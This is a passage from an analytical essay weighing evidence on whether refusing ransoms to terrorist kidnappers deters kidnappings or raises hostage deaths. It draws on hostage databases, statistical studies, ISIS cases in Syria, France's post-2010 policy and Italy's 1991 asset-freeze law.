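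Jenkins found 356 cases involving Americans in this database, more than for any other nationality. Britons came second. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusal, therefore had more cases than France and Germany, which reportedly pay.

The database lacks detail on many incidents, so Loertscher and Milton (2015), in *Held Hostage*, built a new one at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. They defined Westerners as citizens of the 34 countries then in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which included Turkey, Japan and South Korea. They counted Westerners whom terrorists, militias, pirates, tribes or unidentified groups had kidnapped outside those countries since 2001. Four existing databases yielded 664 victims, and only a third of the entries overlapped. The researchers found another 821 by searching news reports and academic studies,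 with the help of a US intelligence unit's list of over 3,000 articles, which brought the total to 1,485 people in 657 incidents.

*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study by the Washington think tank New America, used a separate database of 1,185 Western hostages of terrorists, militants and pirates. It found "no clear link" between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage.

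| Nationality | Jenkins: cases, 1970–2016 | Loertscher and Milton: people, 2001 to mid-2015 | Of those, taken by jihadists | New America: people, 2001–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 356 | 168 | 38 | 225 |
| British | 149 | 149 | 25 | 137 |
| French | 143 | 136 | 42 | 143 |
| German | 108 | 123 | 34 | not given |
| Italian | not given | 154 | 27 | 148 |

Jenkins counts cases, and one case can have dozens of victims, so his column is not directly comparable with the others. But the two databases that count people also differ, with 225 Americans in New America's and 168 in the other. New America's covers about a year and a half more, which is unlikely to account for the 57 additional hostages.

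The missing cases may not be spread evenly across countries. Families and governments often ask the press to keep quiet about a kidnapping. Loertscher and Milton found no reporting from the time on the 2008 kidnapping of Jere Van Dyk, an American journalist who first spoke about it publicly two years later. A government that intends to pay has an extra reason to avoid publicity. If such governments keep more cases out of the news, the databases will make their citizens look safer than they are.

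Even complete counts would not show who was most at risk, because nobody knows how many people of each nationality kidnappers could have reached. If 30,000 Americans and 10,000 French citizens had worked in dangerous areas, New America's totals would mean that kidnappers took 0.75 percent of the Americans and 1.4 percent of the French. The French rate would be almost twice the American rate, which would favor refusal, but the raw counts would hide this. If equal numbers had been exposed, the same totals would suggest that kidnappers preferred Americans. Loertscher and Milton explain that a proper comparison would require the number of foreigners in each country, region and locality where kidnappings happened, and this information is mostly unavailable.

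Population is a poor substitute for the number of people exposed to kidnappers. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain or France, so Americans look relatively safe per head, but most of them never go near a kidnapper. Britain and France are a better match because they have similar populations and long histories of involvement overseas, but opposite reputations for paying ransoms. Jenkins found 149 British cases and 143 French ones.

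Another problem is that many of these kidnappers had little reason to care about government policy. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans, and Jenkins thinks most were criminals seeking cash, which families and employers could pay. Including these cases makes any effect of the policy harder to see.

Loertscher and Milton's figures allow a rough correction for how many people of each nationality were exposed to kidnapping. Private parties can usually pay pirates and ordinary criminals, whatever a government's policy toward terrorists, so kidnappings by groups other than jihadists give some idea of that exposure. If jihadists avoided Americans and Britons, they should account for a smaller share of American and British victims than of French, German and Italian ones. Jihadists took 63 of the 317 American and British victims (20 percent) and 103 of the 413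 French, German and Italian victims (25 percent).

But two incidents account for most of this gap. In 2003, jihadists captured a group of tourists in Algeria that included 16 Germans, and in 2013, Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, took a French family of seven in Cameroon. Without these two incidents, the share for the three continental countries falls to 20.5 percent. The comparison also depends on jihadists and other kidnappers having had access to the same mix of foreigners, which is doubtful because they often operated in different places.

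The figures for al-Qaeda are more favorable to refusal. The *New York Times* reporter Rukmini Callimachi said in an interview (WRVO, 2014) that Americans made up less than 6 percent of the 53 known hostages taken by al-Qaeda's direct affiliates in the previous five years. She thought the policy had protected Americans from being seized, but had not protected those who were captured. In New America's database, which covers a longer period, eight of the 130 Western captives of al-Qaeda and its affiliates were American, or about 6 percent, compared with 19 percent of all the Western hostages in the database.

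Geography could explain much of that difference. One of al-Qaeda's most active kidnapping branches operated in North Africa and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, where France has had close ties since colonial times. Of the 27 French citizens whom jihadists kidnapped in Africa, 22 were in Cameroon, Niger or Mali. ISIS and its predecessors, which took 15 Americans, did much of their kidnapping in Iraq, where Americans were more numerous.

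Loertscher and Milton also looked at trends. If jihadists had gradually learned which governments paid, kidnappings of those governments' citizens should have grown faster than kidnappings of Westerners in general. Jihadist kidnappings roughly doubled, from an average of eight a year in 2001–2009 to 17 a year in 2010–2014. The increases for Turkey, Italy and Germany were similar to the overall increase, and the French numbers rose and fell without a clear trend. They took this as a reason to doubt that jihadists chose victims by nationality. But they said they had not set out to measure how negotiations affect later kidnappings, so their study is weaker evidence against deterrence than some summaries suggest.

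Small numbers limit all these comparisons. Jenkins's data contain about eight kidnappings of Americans a year, with annual totals between one and 19. Suppose the no-concessions policy had cut the average by a fifth, from 8 to 6.4. Even if kidnappings otherwise occurred at a steady rate, an analyst would need about 22 years of data before the change and 22 after to distinguish the fall from chance by the usual statistical standard. The database starts in 1970, only three years before Nixon announced the policy.

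### What happens after concessions

Brandt and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking whether kidnappings become more frequent after kidnappers win concessions. They used a Poisson changepoint model. A Poisson model describes how many events to expect in a period if they happen independently at a constant rate. If kidnappings average two a month, for example, about 14 percent of months will have none and 5 percent will have five or more, just by chance. A month with many kidnappings therefore doesn't prove that the rate has changed.

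A changepoint is a date when the underlying rate shifts, perhaps because a war begins or a new group takes up kidnapping. The model searches for dates where the counts before and after differ by more than chance would likely produce. The Bayesian version that Brandt and colleagues used gives a range of possible dates and rates, each with a probability, instead of a single best guess. Researchers can add other factors to the model, such as the kidnappers' past success in negotiations, and estimate how much the rate rises or falls with each. Allowing for changepoints makes researchers less likely to mistake a general surge in terrorism for the result of a particular concession.

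The researchers compared the United States and Britain with two other groups. One was the European Union without Britain. The other was ten countries they called "concessionaires": Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Eight of the ten were also in the European Union, so similar results for these two groups do not independently confirm each other.

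The share of cases in which the kidnappers obtained concessions, as Jenkins reports it, was as follows:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Kidnappers sometimes won concessions for American hostages, probably in part because other governments made concessions on the Americans' behalf. In the earlier period, the concession rate was higher for Americans than for citizens of countries that make concessions, and the arms sales to Iran may have contributed to this. After 2000, those countries gave in about twice as often as the United States and Britain. The true difference could be larger, since governments that pay ransoms usually deny it.

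This model produced the estimate that concessions led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, and the lower estimate for 1978–2013. According to Jenkins, concessions raised the typical monthly rate by 80 percent for the European Union after 2006 and by 72 percent for the concessionaires after 2008. Brandt and colleagues calculated that the United States and Britain avoided an 87 percent increase by refusing concessions. Because terrorists would still kidnap Americans and Britons for publicity or out of grievance, they did not conclude that refusal makes these citizens safe.

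An earlier study, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), reached a similar conclusion. It analyzed kidnappings, aircraft hijackings and other hostage incidents separately, and found that past concessions affected later kidnappings more than deaths or violent endings did. Kidnappings also tended to rise when hijackings fell, and vice versa. Terrorists may have been switching between tactics, in which case a policy that reduced kidnapping could lead to more attacks of another kind.

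The American concession rate fell after 2000, and Jenkins's count of kidnapped Americans dropped from 118 in the 1990s to 48 in the following decade. Deterrence would predict this, but changes in who was kidnapping, and where, could account for the whole drop. The 1990s cases were largely ransom kidnappings in Colombia, Guatemala, Mexico and Brazil, often by criminals who expected private parties to pay. Kidnapping of Americans then shifted to Iraq and Afghanistan.

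The statistical studies face a similar difficulty, since kidnappers don't win concessions at random. A changepoint can account for a general jump in the rate, but it can't separate a group's strength from its success in negotiations if the two grow together. Jenkins calls the 2016 findings robust but thinks the circumstances behind them need a much closer look.

### How both results could be true

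The victim counts and the statistical studies could both be right, because they measure different things. Concessions could cause many more kidnappings without making citizens of paying countries more likely to be kidnapped than anyone else. This would happen if kidnappers seized whichever foreigners they could find and learned only later how much ransom each could bring.

Suppose that Americans are a fifth of the foreigners a kidnapper could take, and that 60 percent of all captives bring a ransom. The US government then reduces the rate for Americans to 10 percent. A kidnapper who can't tell foreigners apart now expects a ransom from 50 percent of captives, down from 60. Kidnapping becomes slightly less profitable, and every foreigner benefits equally. A comparison of nationalities would show no effect, even though the policy had prevented some kidnappings.

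King's College London's *Uncoordinated International Ban on Terrorist Kidnap-for-Ransom Demands Leaves Citizens at Greater Risk* (2017) argues that ransoms paid by some countries endanger citizens of every country, because the money pays for further kidnappings. This spillover is also a problem for Brandt and colleagues' study. If a French ransom leads to the kidnapping of an American, a study that links kidnappings in each group of countries to that group's own concessions will miss part of the harm.

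There is good evidence that many kidnappers don't choose victims by nationality. In 2015 gunmen in Nigeria seized Santiago Lopez Mendez, an Argentine agricultural engineer, from a field. When he tried to explain where he was from, the gunmen confused South America with the United States. Beatrice Stockly, a Swiss missionary, had lived in Timbuktu for several years before armed groups captured the city in 2012 and kidnapped her. Loertscher and Milton argue that she became a hostage because the jihadists' territory had expanded to include her home.

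Even famous kidnappings may have involved less planning than governments believed. A United Nations summary of the 2003 kidnapping of 32 European tourists in Algeria describes months of preparation, with hidden camps and stores of food and fuel. The Algerian newspaper *El Watan* reported that the group had made these preparations to ambush soldiers 500 miles away and had approached the tourists to steal their vehicles. A survivor likewise recalled that the kidnappers were on their way to buy weapons when they decided that ransoms could pay for them.

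Other kidnappers did choose their targets. In 2001 Abu Sayyaf, a Philippine militant group, sent 21 men about 300 miles by sea to raid a diving resort popular with foreigners. They attacked the wrong resort but still captured three Americans. Senior al-Qaeda figures also recommended targeting particular nationalities, though often for political reasons. A letter found in Osama bin Laden's house urged followers to target citizens of countries with troops in Afghanistan. In 2012 his successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, called for the capture of Westerners, especially Americans, to exchange for prisoners. For kidnappers with these aims, an American's political value could outweigh the low chance of a ransom. Refusing concessions might therefore reduce kidnappings of Americans for money even if Americans remained among the most frequent victims overall.

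Diversion would produce the opposite error. If kidnappers switched from Americans to Germans, refusal would seem to deter kidnapping when it had only changed the victims. A similar shift happened within Argentina, where guerrillas began kidnapping company executives after the government took a hard line.

### Newer data

More recent data could support a better test. *Introducing Transnational Terrorist Hostage Event (TTHE) Data Set, 1978 to 2018* (Kim, George and Sandler, 2021) describes a dataset of 1,974 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges, with up to 50 facts about each, including whom the terrorists made demands on, what they wanted and how negotiations ended. The hostage records in *ITERATE, International terrorism*, an older, linked database, contain 1,410 incidents and stop in 2007. But Kim and colleagues used the new data to study when hostage-takers succeed, not whether success leads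 to more kidnapping.

No independent team appears to have repeated the 2016 analysis with the longer series. The survey of kidnapping research in *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?*, a later study of why insurgents kidnap, cites only the 2009 and 2016 papers for the effect of no-concessions policies. Todd Sandler co-wrote both, so the main statistical case for refusal comes from one group of researchers.

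A 2025 study by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga examined how ransoms affect terrorist violence. As Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* explains, they compared attacks by two rival jihadist groups in West Africa, one linked to al-Qaeda and the other to Islamic State, between 2017 and 2023. They measured how each group's activity changed in the 90 days after a ransom, using the unpaid group to estimate what would have happened without the payment. After two payments to the al-Qaeda affiliate, its attacks became more frequent or more intense, but other payments had no such effect. This is some evidence for denying terrorists funds, but little evidence about whether refusing to pay deters kidnapping, because the study measured attacks of all kinds and covered few ransoms.

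Ransom payments continue in the Sahel. The United Arab Emirates reportedly made one in October 2025, according to allAfrica's *Sahel*. But it will become harder to measure the effect of such payments by counting Western victims, because far fewer foreigners live in or visit the region than a decade ago and kidnappers now take more local civilians, as The Africanists' *Kidnapping in the Sahel has become an industry* describes. Kidnappings of Europeans could therefore fall sharply even if every European government paid.

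## What happens to hostages whose governments refuse

Among Western hostages held by jihadists, Americans and Britons are much more likely to die than others. Their governments' refusal to pay probably explains part of the difference, but jihadists also have other reasons to kill them, and researchers have not managed to separate the two causes.

In New America's database of 1,185 Western hostages between 2001 and 2016, 43 percent of the Americans died, remained in captivity or were unaccounted for, compared with 19 percent of all the Westerners. Excluding cases with unknown outcomes, the figures fall to 28 and 12 percent. Captors murdered 90 of the hostages, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons, although Americans made up only about a fifth of all the hostages.

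The differences are larger among hostages of jihadist groups. Eighty-one percent of those from European Union countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33 percent of the Britons and 25 percent of the Americans. Loertscher and Milton found a similar pattern in their West Point data. Jihadists executed 18 of the 38 Americans they held, or 47 percent, compared with 12 percent of other Westerners.

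| Nationality | Released by jihadists | Executed by jihadists | Executed by other captors |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 16–18% | 47% | 15% |
| British | 24% | 32% | 6% |
| French | 69% | just over 15% | 3% |
| German | 50% | 0% | 7% |
| Italian | 81% | 7% | 3% |
| Turkish | 85% | 13% | 2% |

Escapes, rescues, other deaths and unknown outcomes account for the rest. Loertscher and Milton give the American release rate as 16 percent in one place and 18 percent in another. Because the 47 percent figure is based on only 38 Americans, it has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, but even the bottom of that range is more than twice the rate for other Westerners.

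### The ISIS hostages in Syria

The hostages ISIS held in Syria allow an unusually close comparison because one group held people from many countries together. There were about 24 journalists and aid workers between November 2012 and the summer of 2014, according to *The Pen and the Sword* by the BBC correspondent Paul Wood. For periods they lived in near-total darkness on about a teacup of food a day, according to *ISIS Hostages*, an International Business Times summary of a *New York Times* investigation based partly on interviews with former cellmates. The guards treated James Foley worst, with long beatings, waterboarding and mock executions.

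In 2014 ISIS released its Spanish hostages first, then the French, and then an Italian, a German and a Dane, as the press-freedom advocate Joel Simon recounts in *We Want to Negotiate*. Security officials told Ferran and Keneally of ABC News that ISIS had reportedly received $2 million to $3 million for each of several Europeans. In August ISIS began killing its American hostages, and then the British.

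Militants seized two aid workers, David Haines of Britain and Federico Motka of Italy, while they were traveling together in March 2013, and ISIS kept them in the same prison. Motka went free in May 2014, and ISIS beheaded Haines four months later. In all, 14 of the 16 continental Europeans went home, but all four Americans died. ISIS murdered James Foley, Steven Sotloff and Peter Kassig, and Kayla Mueller died in captivity.

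Differences between kidnapping groups can't explain this result, but ISIS's hostility to the United States and Britain might. The United States began bombing ISIS in August 2014, shortly before the first beheading, and by then the Europeans whose governments paid had been released. Refusing to pay probably contributed too, because it meant ISIS still held American and British hostages when it wanted revenge.

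ISIS was also willing to sell captives who had no Western government supporting them. Hinnant's *Ransomed* describes how a bishop raised millions in donations to free 226 Assyrian Christians. The effort took more than a year, and ISIS killed three captives on video before releasing the others.

Security Praxis' *Kidnapped by Terrorists* recounts a 2007 case in Afghanistan in which the Taliban seized the Italian journalist Daniele Mastrogiacomo, his Afghan colleague Ajmal Naqshbandi and their driver. They soon beheaded the driver. Under pressure from Rome, the Afghan government freed five Taliban prisoners in exchange for the two journalists, but the Taliban released only Mastrogiacomo and demanded two more prisoners for Naqshbandi. The government refused, and they killed him. Anti-American feeling was not a factor in this case. Opponents of concessions can cite it as easily as supporters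 can, since the captors broke the first deal and then demanded more prisoners.

### France after 2010

France is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government hardens its policy. In 2010 a raid failed to free Michel Germaneau, an aid worker held by al-Qaeda's North African branch, and his captors murdered him. President Nicolas Sarkozy called the raid a "major turning point", and France resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's database, 12 came after the raid, and New America attributes the increase to the new policy.

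However, New America does not compare the number of French hostages before and after 2010, so a hostage's chances of survival may not have worsened. Germaneau and four others died in rescue attempts or in reprisal for raids that France had carried out or threatened, so their deaths are better evidence of the danger of raids than of the danger of withholding a ransom. France also did not stop paying altogether, since it reportedly paid ISIS in 2014.

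The Somali group al-Shabaab held Denis Allex, a French intelligence officer, for more than three years without killing him, although France had not met its demand for prisoners. French commandos tried to rescue him in January 2013, and two of them died. Al-Shabaab said it would execute Allex in retaliation, though Loertscher and Milton think he may have died during the raid.

By one count, rescuers tried to free 42 Western hostages from jihadists, and eight of the hostages (19 percent) died. Among hostages held by other captors, 5 percent died in rescue attempts. The 81 percent survival rate in jihadist cases is higher than an American hostage's chance of release, but governments presumably attempt rescues when their intelligence is strong, so most hostages would not have the same odds.

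A raid can also kill a hostage whose release others have already paid for. In 2014 the American Luke Somers and the South African Pierre Korkie died when US forces tried to rescue them from al-Qaeda in Yemen. Korkie was due to be released within hours, after a payment of $200,000.

### Other reasons Americans die

Jenkins thinks refusal may be only part of the reason for the high American death rate, and that the jihadists' hatred of the United States was a major factor. The figures cover the period of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when many captors wanted vengeance. Yet jihadists released 69 percent of their French hostages, even though the leader of al-Qaeda's North African branch had named France as its principal enemy.

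Cases involving non-jihadist kidnappers help test both explanations. Families and employers could often lawfully pay these kidnappers, so the US government's refusal to pay should have mattered less. Yet the kidnappers executed 15 percent of their American hostages and 3 percent of their hostages from other countries. That fivefold difference, compared with a fourfold one among jihadists, suggests that something besides refusal endangers Americans.

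In percentage points, however, the American disadvantage was 12 with other captors and 35 with jihadists, so refusal could still explain much of the 23-point difference. The British figures fit that explanation better, since the execution rate rose from 6 percent with other captors to 32 percent with jihadists. The test is imperfect because some of the other groups were also designated terrorist organizations.

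A hostage's fate also depended on which group held them. ISIS and its predecessors executed 45 percent of their Western hostages, leaving aside a few mass kidnappings. The figure was 9 percent for the Taliban and al-Qaeda's North African branch. Jabhat al-Nusra, al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate, had executed no Westerners by 2015. It held the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis for 22 months and released him in 2014 after Qatar negotiated. Everyone involved denied that anyone had paid a ransom.

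Americans did worse than other hostages even when they had the same captors. A New America study found that ISIS and its predecessors murdered 13 of their 15 American hostages. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates freed more than three-quarters of their 130 Western captives but only two of the eight Americans. Of the other six, three were murdered by their captors, one died in an American drone strike, one died in a rescue attempt, and one was still captive when the study appeared.

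Some of the American hostages were soldiers, and jihadists were especially likely to kill soldiers. The predecessors of ISIS executed seven members of the US military. Excluding those seven, jihadists executed 11 of 31 Americans, or 35 percent. That rate is probably too low, because it leaves out soldiers who were killed but counts any who survived.

The timing of the killings suggests that many captors had no interest in bargaining. Loertscher and Milton found that 73 percent of jihadists' executions took place in the first 30 days, before most negotiations could have produced a deal. Some captors may have killed Americans quickly because they expected no ransom, but others probably intended to kill them from the start. Execution was much less common after the first month, accounting for 5 percent of the cases that ended during the rest of the first year.

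Comparing hostages by nationality, however, understates the difference in outcomes between those who were ransomed and those who were not. Some Americans went free because a family or employer paid, and some Europeans had nobody to pay for them.

*Terrorist Kidnappings for Ransom* (Mullen, 2015) examined cases in which kidnappers had demanded a ransom. Using logistic regression to control for other factors, it found that kidnappers were significantly less likely to kill the hostage if they were paid. This result may exaggerate the benefit of paying, because kidnappers who mean to sell a hostage are both more likely to receive a ransom and less likely to kill.

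Loertscher and Milton (2017) come closest to an adjusted comparison of nationalities. In *Prisoners and Politics*, they examined more than 1,000 hostages of terrorist groups, considering characteristics of the hostage, the country and the group. A hostage's nationality and occupation both had significant effects on whether the captors released or executed them, and the nature of the group also mattered. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due only to the jobs Americans were doing or the groups that captured them. But captors can infer from a hostage's nationality both whether to expect a ransom and whether they are holding an enemy, so the study can't isolate the effect of refusal.

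Recent American cases are too few to show much about what happens to hostages when governments refuse concessions. In *Bringing Americans Home*, Richards (2025) counted 18 Americans who died in captivity abroad from 2015 to 2024, down from 22 in the previous decade, including Hersh Goldberg-Polin, whom Hamas murdered in Gaza in August 2024. The count also includes people detained by foreign governments, most of whom the no-concessions policy does not cover. The Foley Foundation's *Bringing Americans Home* (2026) lists only eight American hostages in 2025, including one kidnapped in Niger in October, compared with 66 people wrongfully detained by states. Three of the eight hostages went free, and none is known to have died.

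### How many kidnappings refusal would have to prevent

A policy that makes each kidnapping deadlier can still save lives if it prevents enough kidnappings. Suppose that jihadists seize 100 citizens of a country that pays ransoms and kill 12 of them. The country then refuses to pay, and the death rate rises to 47 percent. Twelve people will still die if jihadists seize about 26, so kidnappings have to fall by about 74 percent to keep deaths from rising. In general, the required fall is

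1 − (death rate if the government pays ÷ death rate if it refuses)

This example assumes that refusal alone explains why jihadists kill 47 percent of their American hostages but only 12 percent of their other Western hostages. If hostility toward Americans explains some of the gap, more than 12 percent of American hostages would die even if Washington paid. Refusal would then cause fewer deaths than the example assumes, so it would need to prevent less harm to offset them.

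| Share of the gap due to refusal | American death rate if Washington paid | Fall in kidnappings needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 74% |
| Three-quarters | 20.8% | 56% |
| Half | 29.5% | 37% |
| One-quarter | 38.3% | 19% |

Brandt and colleagues estimate that there are 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings after concessions. If refusal undid the whole increase, kidnappings would fall by 39 to 47 percent (from 164 or 187 to 100). That is far less than the 74 percent needed if refusal caused the whole gap. It would be enough if refusal caused no more than about half of the gap, or about three-fifths at the upper estimate. Their lower estimates for 1978–2013 imply a fall of 21 to 36 percent, which would be enough only if refusal caused no more than roughly a quarter to a half of the gap.

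Based on these numbers, refusal could either reduce or increase the number of Americans killed. The full gap in death rates probably overstates the harm of refusal, for the reasons above. The deterrence estimate may overstate the benefit, since kidnappers don't win concessions at random. That estimate also covers terrorists of all kinds, while the death rates are for hostages held by jihadists, some of whom wanted to kill Americans more than they wanted money.

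The calculation leaves out any protection that an American refusal gives other foreigners and the extra years that a surviving hostage may spend in captivity.

### The families' case and the refusers' reply

Simon spoke to Foley's mother, Diane, while her son was a captive. He worried that helping the family raise a ransom would encourage the kidnapping of other journalists. He recalls in PopMatters' *Should America Negotiate with Terrorists?* that she called this logical but asked how he knew it was true. He concluded that governments should refuse concessions only if they have "incontrovertible evidence that many other lives will be saved". Richards quotes this passage in making a moral case for at least talking to captors.

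Simon also objects to announcing a refusal in advance. He argues that captors have a reason to keep a hostage alive only while they think the hostage is worth something, and that negotiations can produce intelligence for a rescue or a prosecution even if nobody pays. An announcement that discourages some kidnappings could therefore endanger people who are kidnapped anyway.

Simon overstates the death rate when he says that 75 percent of Americans kidnapped by terrorists are killed. He appears to count everyone except the 25 percent who went free as dead, although some were still captive.

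Families also complained that secrecy left them powerless. The journalist Lawrence Wright told KVNF (2015) that the families of Americans missing in Syria had no influence with ISIS or Washington as long as they stayed divided and quiet. The news blackout also kept other journalists and aid workers from realizing how dangerous Syria had become.

Supporters of refusal argue that ransoms endanger future victims and pay for other violence. Ferran and Keneally reported in 2014 that, according to US Treasury officials, terrorist organizations had received at least $165 million in ransoms since 2008.

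Ransoms were only a small part of ISIS's income, but they became a main source of funds for al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen, as they had been for guerrillas in Argentina and Colombia. Jenkins notes that Uruguay's Tupamaros needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentine guerrillas could make more than that from one kidnapping.

Money paid to ordinary criminals can reach terrorists too. Al-Shabaab agreed with Somali pirates to take 20 percent of the ransoms for ships they brought to its territory, and it reportedly collected $1.1 million this way in 2011, according to Loertscher and Milton.

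Even if refusal causes the entire gap in death rates, paying saves about 35 lives for every 100 hostages. That benefit would be canceled if every 100 ransoms led to about 35 additional deaths elsewhere. Many of the people a ransom-funded group kills are probably locals, who don't appear in databases of Western hostages. But nobody has reliably measured how many deaths a typical ransom causes, and the number is probably much lower for a group that already has plenty of money.

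Simon answers that refusal can also reward terrorists, because they use execution videos as propaganda. He argues that preventing those videos might do more for national security than withholding the ransom. That argument is strongest for ISIS, which needed ransoms least and got the most propaganda from its killings. It is weaker for groups like al-Qaeda's North African branch, which depended on ransoms and executed relatively few of its hostages.

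## Laws that stopped families paying: Italy and Colombia

When a government refuses to pay kidnappers, they can still collect from relatives. In the early 1990s Italy and Colombia passed laws to prevent families from raising a ransom. These laws are the closest thing to an experiment in stopping private victims from paying. Italy kept its law, and kidnapping there almost disappeared. Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down much of its law after ten months, and kidnapping later rose to record levels. Kidnappings were already falling in both countries before the laws took effect, however, so this contrast is weaker evidence for such laws than it seems.

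### What the Italian law did

Organized crime groups carried out most ransom kidnappings in Italy. *Kidnappings by the 'Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021) combines police and published records into a database of 654 kidnappings between 1972 and 2012. The paper attributes 448 of them to the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in the far south, and 133 to gangs from Sardinia. 'Ndrangheta groups often seized people in the industrial north and hid them in the Calabrian mountains. Of the 654 hostages, captors released 440, police or others freed 94, 41 escaped, and 79 (12 percent) died.

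Before 1991, individual magistrates could decide whether to freeze the assets of a hostage's family. In January 1988, the 'Ndrangheta kidnapped Cesare Casella in Pavia. The kidnappers first demanded eight billion lire, worth about €8 million in 2021, then came down to one billion, which the family paid that August. The kidnappers called this a first installment and asked for more. The magistrate, Vincenzo Calia, froze the relatives' bank accounts and later used a planned second payment to ambush the gang, and officers captured one member. Casella freed himself in January 1990, after 743 days.

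Italy's Law 82 of 15 March 1991 made it compulsory to freeze the property of the hostage and close family. It also restricted insurance against kidnapping and made go-betweens liable to prosecution. But a magistrate could still approve a ransom to help catch the kidnappers, according to *Nuove norme in materia di sequestro di persona a scopo di estorsione* (Nieddu, Salvi and colleagues, 1998), a bill by 17 senators to revise the law.

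### A decline that began before the law

The law looks very effective in the simplest before-and-after comparison. Official figures in The Irish Times' *The ransom option* show 631 people kidnapped from 1969 to 1991, roughly 28 a year, and 38 from then until late 1997, roughly six a year. The yearly rate fell by about 80 percent.

But most of the decline came before the 1991 law. Barbieri and Mete count 511 kidnappings in 1974–1984, or 46 a year, and 102 in 1985–1994, or 10 a year. There were few after that. Comparing the averages before and after 1991 is misleading because the earlier average combines the peak years with the quiet late 1980s. This makes the law look responsible for a drop that happened about six years before it.

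Together, the two sets of figures give a rough idea of how much the law could have reduced kidnappings. Since only 38 people were kidnapped after the law, at least 64 of the 102 kidnappings in 1985–1994 must have come before it. The rate was therefore between 10 and 16 a year just before the law and about six a year afterward, a fall of roughly 45 to 65 percent. Other changes in those years also contributed to that fall.

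Freezes may also have contributed to the decline before 1991, because magistrates were already ordering some of them. If so, treating 1991 as the start of the policy understates its effect. Testing this would require knowing how many families' assets magistrates froze each year and how many kidnappers knew about the freezes.

Differences between criminal groups suggest that the earlier decline had another cause. Kidnappings by Calabrians outside Calabria rose sharply in the 1970s, stayed high for about ten years and then dropped back, while kidnappings by other groups were relatively steady. If a general fear of asset freezes had caused the decline, it should have discouraged Sardinian gangs as well.

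In Sardinia itself, the decline in kidnappings fits the timing of the law better. Detotto and colleagues' data on hostages who survived kidnapping there include about 47 from the 1970s, 38 from the 1980s, 16 from the 1990s and three from the 2000s. The largest drop in number came in the 1990s, the decade of the law, although better policing and economic growth could also have contributed.

### Drugs, policing and politics

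Barbieri and Mete call the law "a weak explanatory factor" and examine several others, including the drug trade. From the late 1970s, 'Ndrangheta groups invested money from ransoms and public works contracts in international drug trafficking, especially cocaine, which paid better than kidnapping and carried less risk. This explanation fits the decline in kidnapping in the mid-1980s well, but Barbieri and Mete give it limited weight because some of the remaining kidnapping groups had no drug business to move into.

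Kidnapping also became riskier for the kidnappers. By the 1980s a few families in one part of Calabria carried out most of the 'Ndrangheta's kidnappings. They had become more skilled, but there were fewer of them to investigate. Police got better at identifying kidnappers when they made contact, and the United States offered the use of its satellites. At Luino, near the Swiss border, security forces killed all four members of a gang before it could carry out a kidnapping. The government also took away prison privileges from convicted kidnappers who did not cooperate. The 1991 law also allowed the Interior Ministry to put rival police forces under a single magistrate, so even if the law reduced kidnappings, the freeze may not have been the reason.

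Barbieri and Mete emphasize politics most. In 1987 about 10,000 people marched in Turin to demand the release of a kidnapped boy, Marco Fiora. Two years later Casella's mother, Angela Montagna, appeared in chains in the main square of a Calabrian town, and the national and international press published photographs of her. The mayors of 42 towns resigned in protest at the state's failure to defeat the mafia. The governing Christian Democrats were losing ground to new parties, so they could no longer let kidnappings continue.

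This account explains the end of the kidnapping era better than it explains the main decline. The protests peaked between 1987 and 1990, after the number of kidnappings had collapsed, so the objection about timing applies to political pressure as much as to the law. The evidence also comes largely from one case and its press coverage, which can't show how much each factor contributed. And because political pressure helped produce the law, their effects are hard to separate.

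Barbieri and Mete also doubt that the law stopped payments. They think it highly likely that ransoms continued after 1991, and that the state paid some of them from secret funds, through informers and intermediaries. They acknowledge that nobody can document which cases these were, since the state is unlikely to release the records.

### The case for keeping the freeze

Nieddu and colleagues wanted to amend the law but thought it would be a mistake to repeal it. They argued that it had deterred kidnappers, and pointed out that kidnappings had become less frequent and ransoms smaller. They conceded that nobody could attribute the whole trend to the "hard line", but thought the law had strengthened it.

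They also argued that families could use the freeze to bargain down the kidnappers' demands. This is Schelling's point that a negotiator can gain by having fewer options. A lower ransom could deter kidnappers even if just as many families paid. In the earlier example of a $400,000 ransom, halving the sum would raise the share of families who must pay for the kidnapper to break even from 15 to 30 percent.

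The senators admitted that the law had drawbacks. Families looked for ways around the freeze and secretly contacted the kidnappers, which prolonged captivity. Many relied on professional mediators, some of whom were close to the gangs or belonged to them. Critics said that the law was meant to put magistrates in charge of negotiations but had instead taken control from the families and brought the negotiations under the kidnappers' influence. The senators replied that these mediators had already been taking over negotiations before 1991 and that the law had tried to stop them.

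They also saw an advantage in long captivity, writing that after about six months gangs tended to quarrel and make mistakes that helped the police identify them. That may well have made kidnapping less attractive, but hostages had to endure the extra months.

Their bill would have kept the freeze but let relatives ask a judge to release ransom money if the hostage's life was in real danger. The family would have had to name its negotiators. The judge could not have released any money if the kidnappers had injured the hostage, presumably to discourage them from doing so. The bill would have reduced the conflict between families and magistrates but weakened deterrence, because kidnappers could have obtained a lawful ransom by credibly threatening to kill the hostage.

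### How long captivity lasted

Detotto and colleagues studied 134 people kidnapped in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. The victims spent an average of 57 days in captivity, and their families or others paid a ransom in three-quarters of cases. The researchers estimated how the 1991 law changed the chance that captivity would end on any given day. They expressed this as a hazard ratio, where 1 means no change and 2 means that release is twice as likely each day, so any figure above 1 implies shorter captivity.

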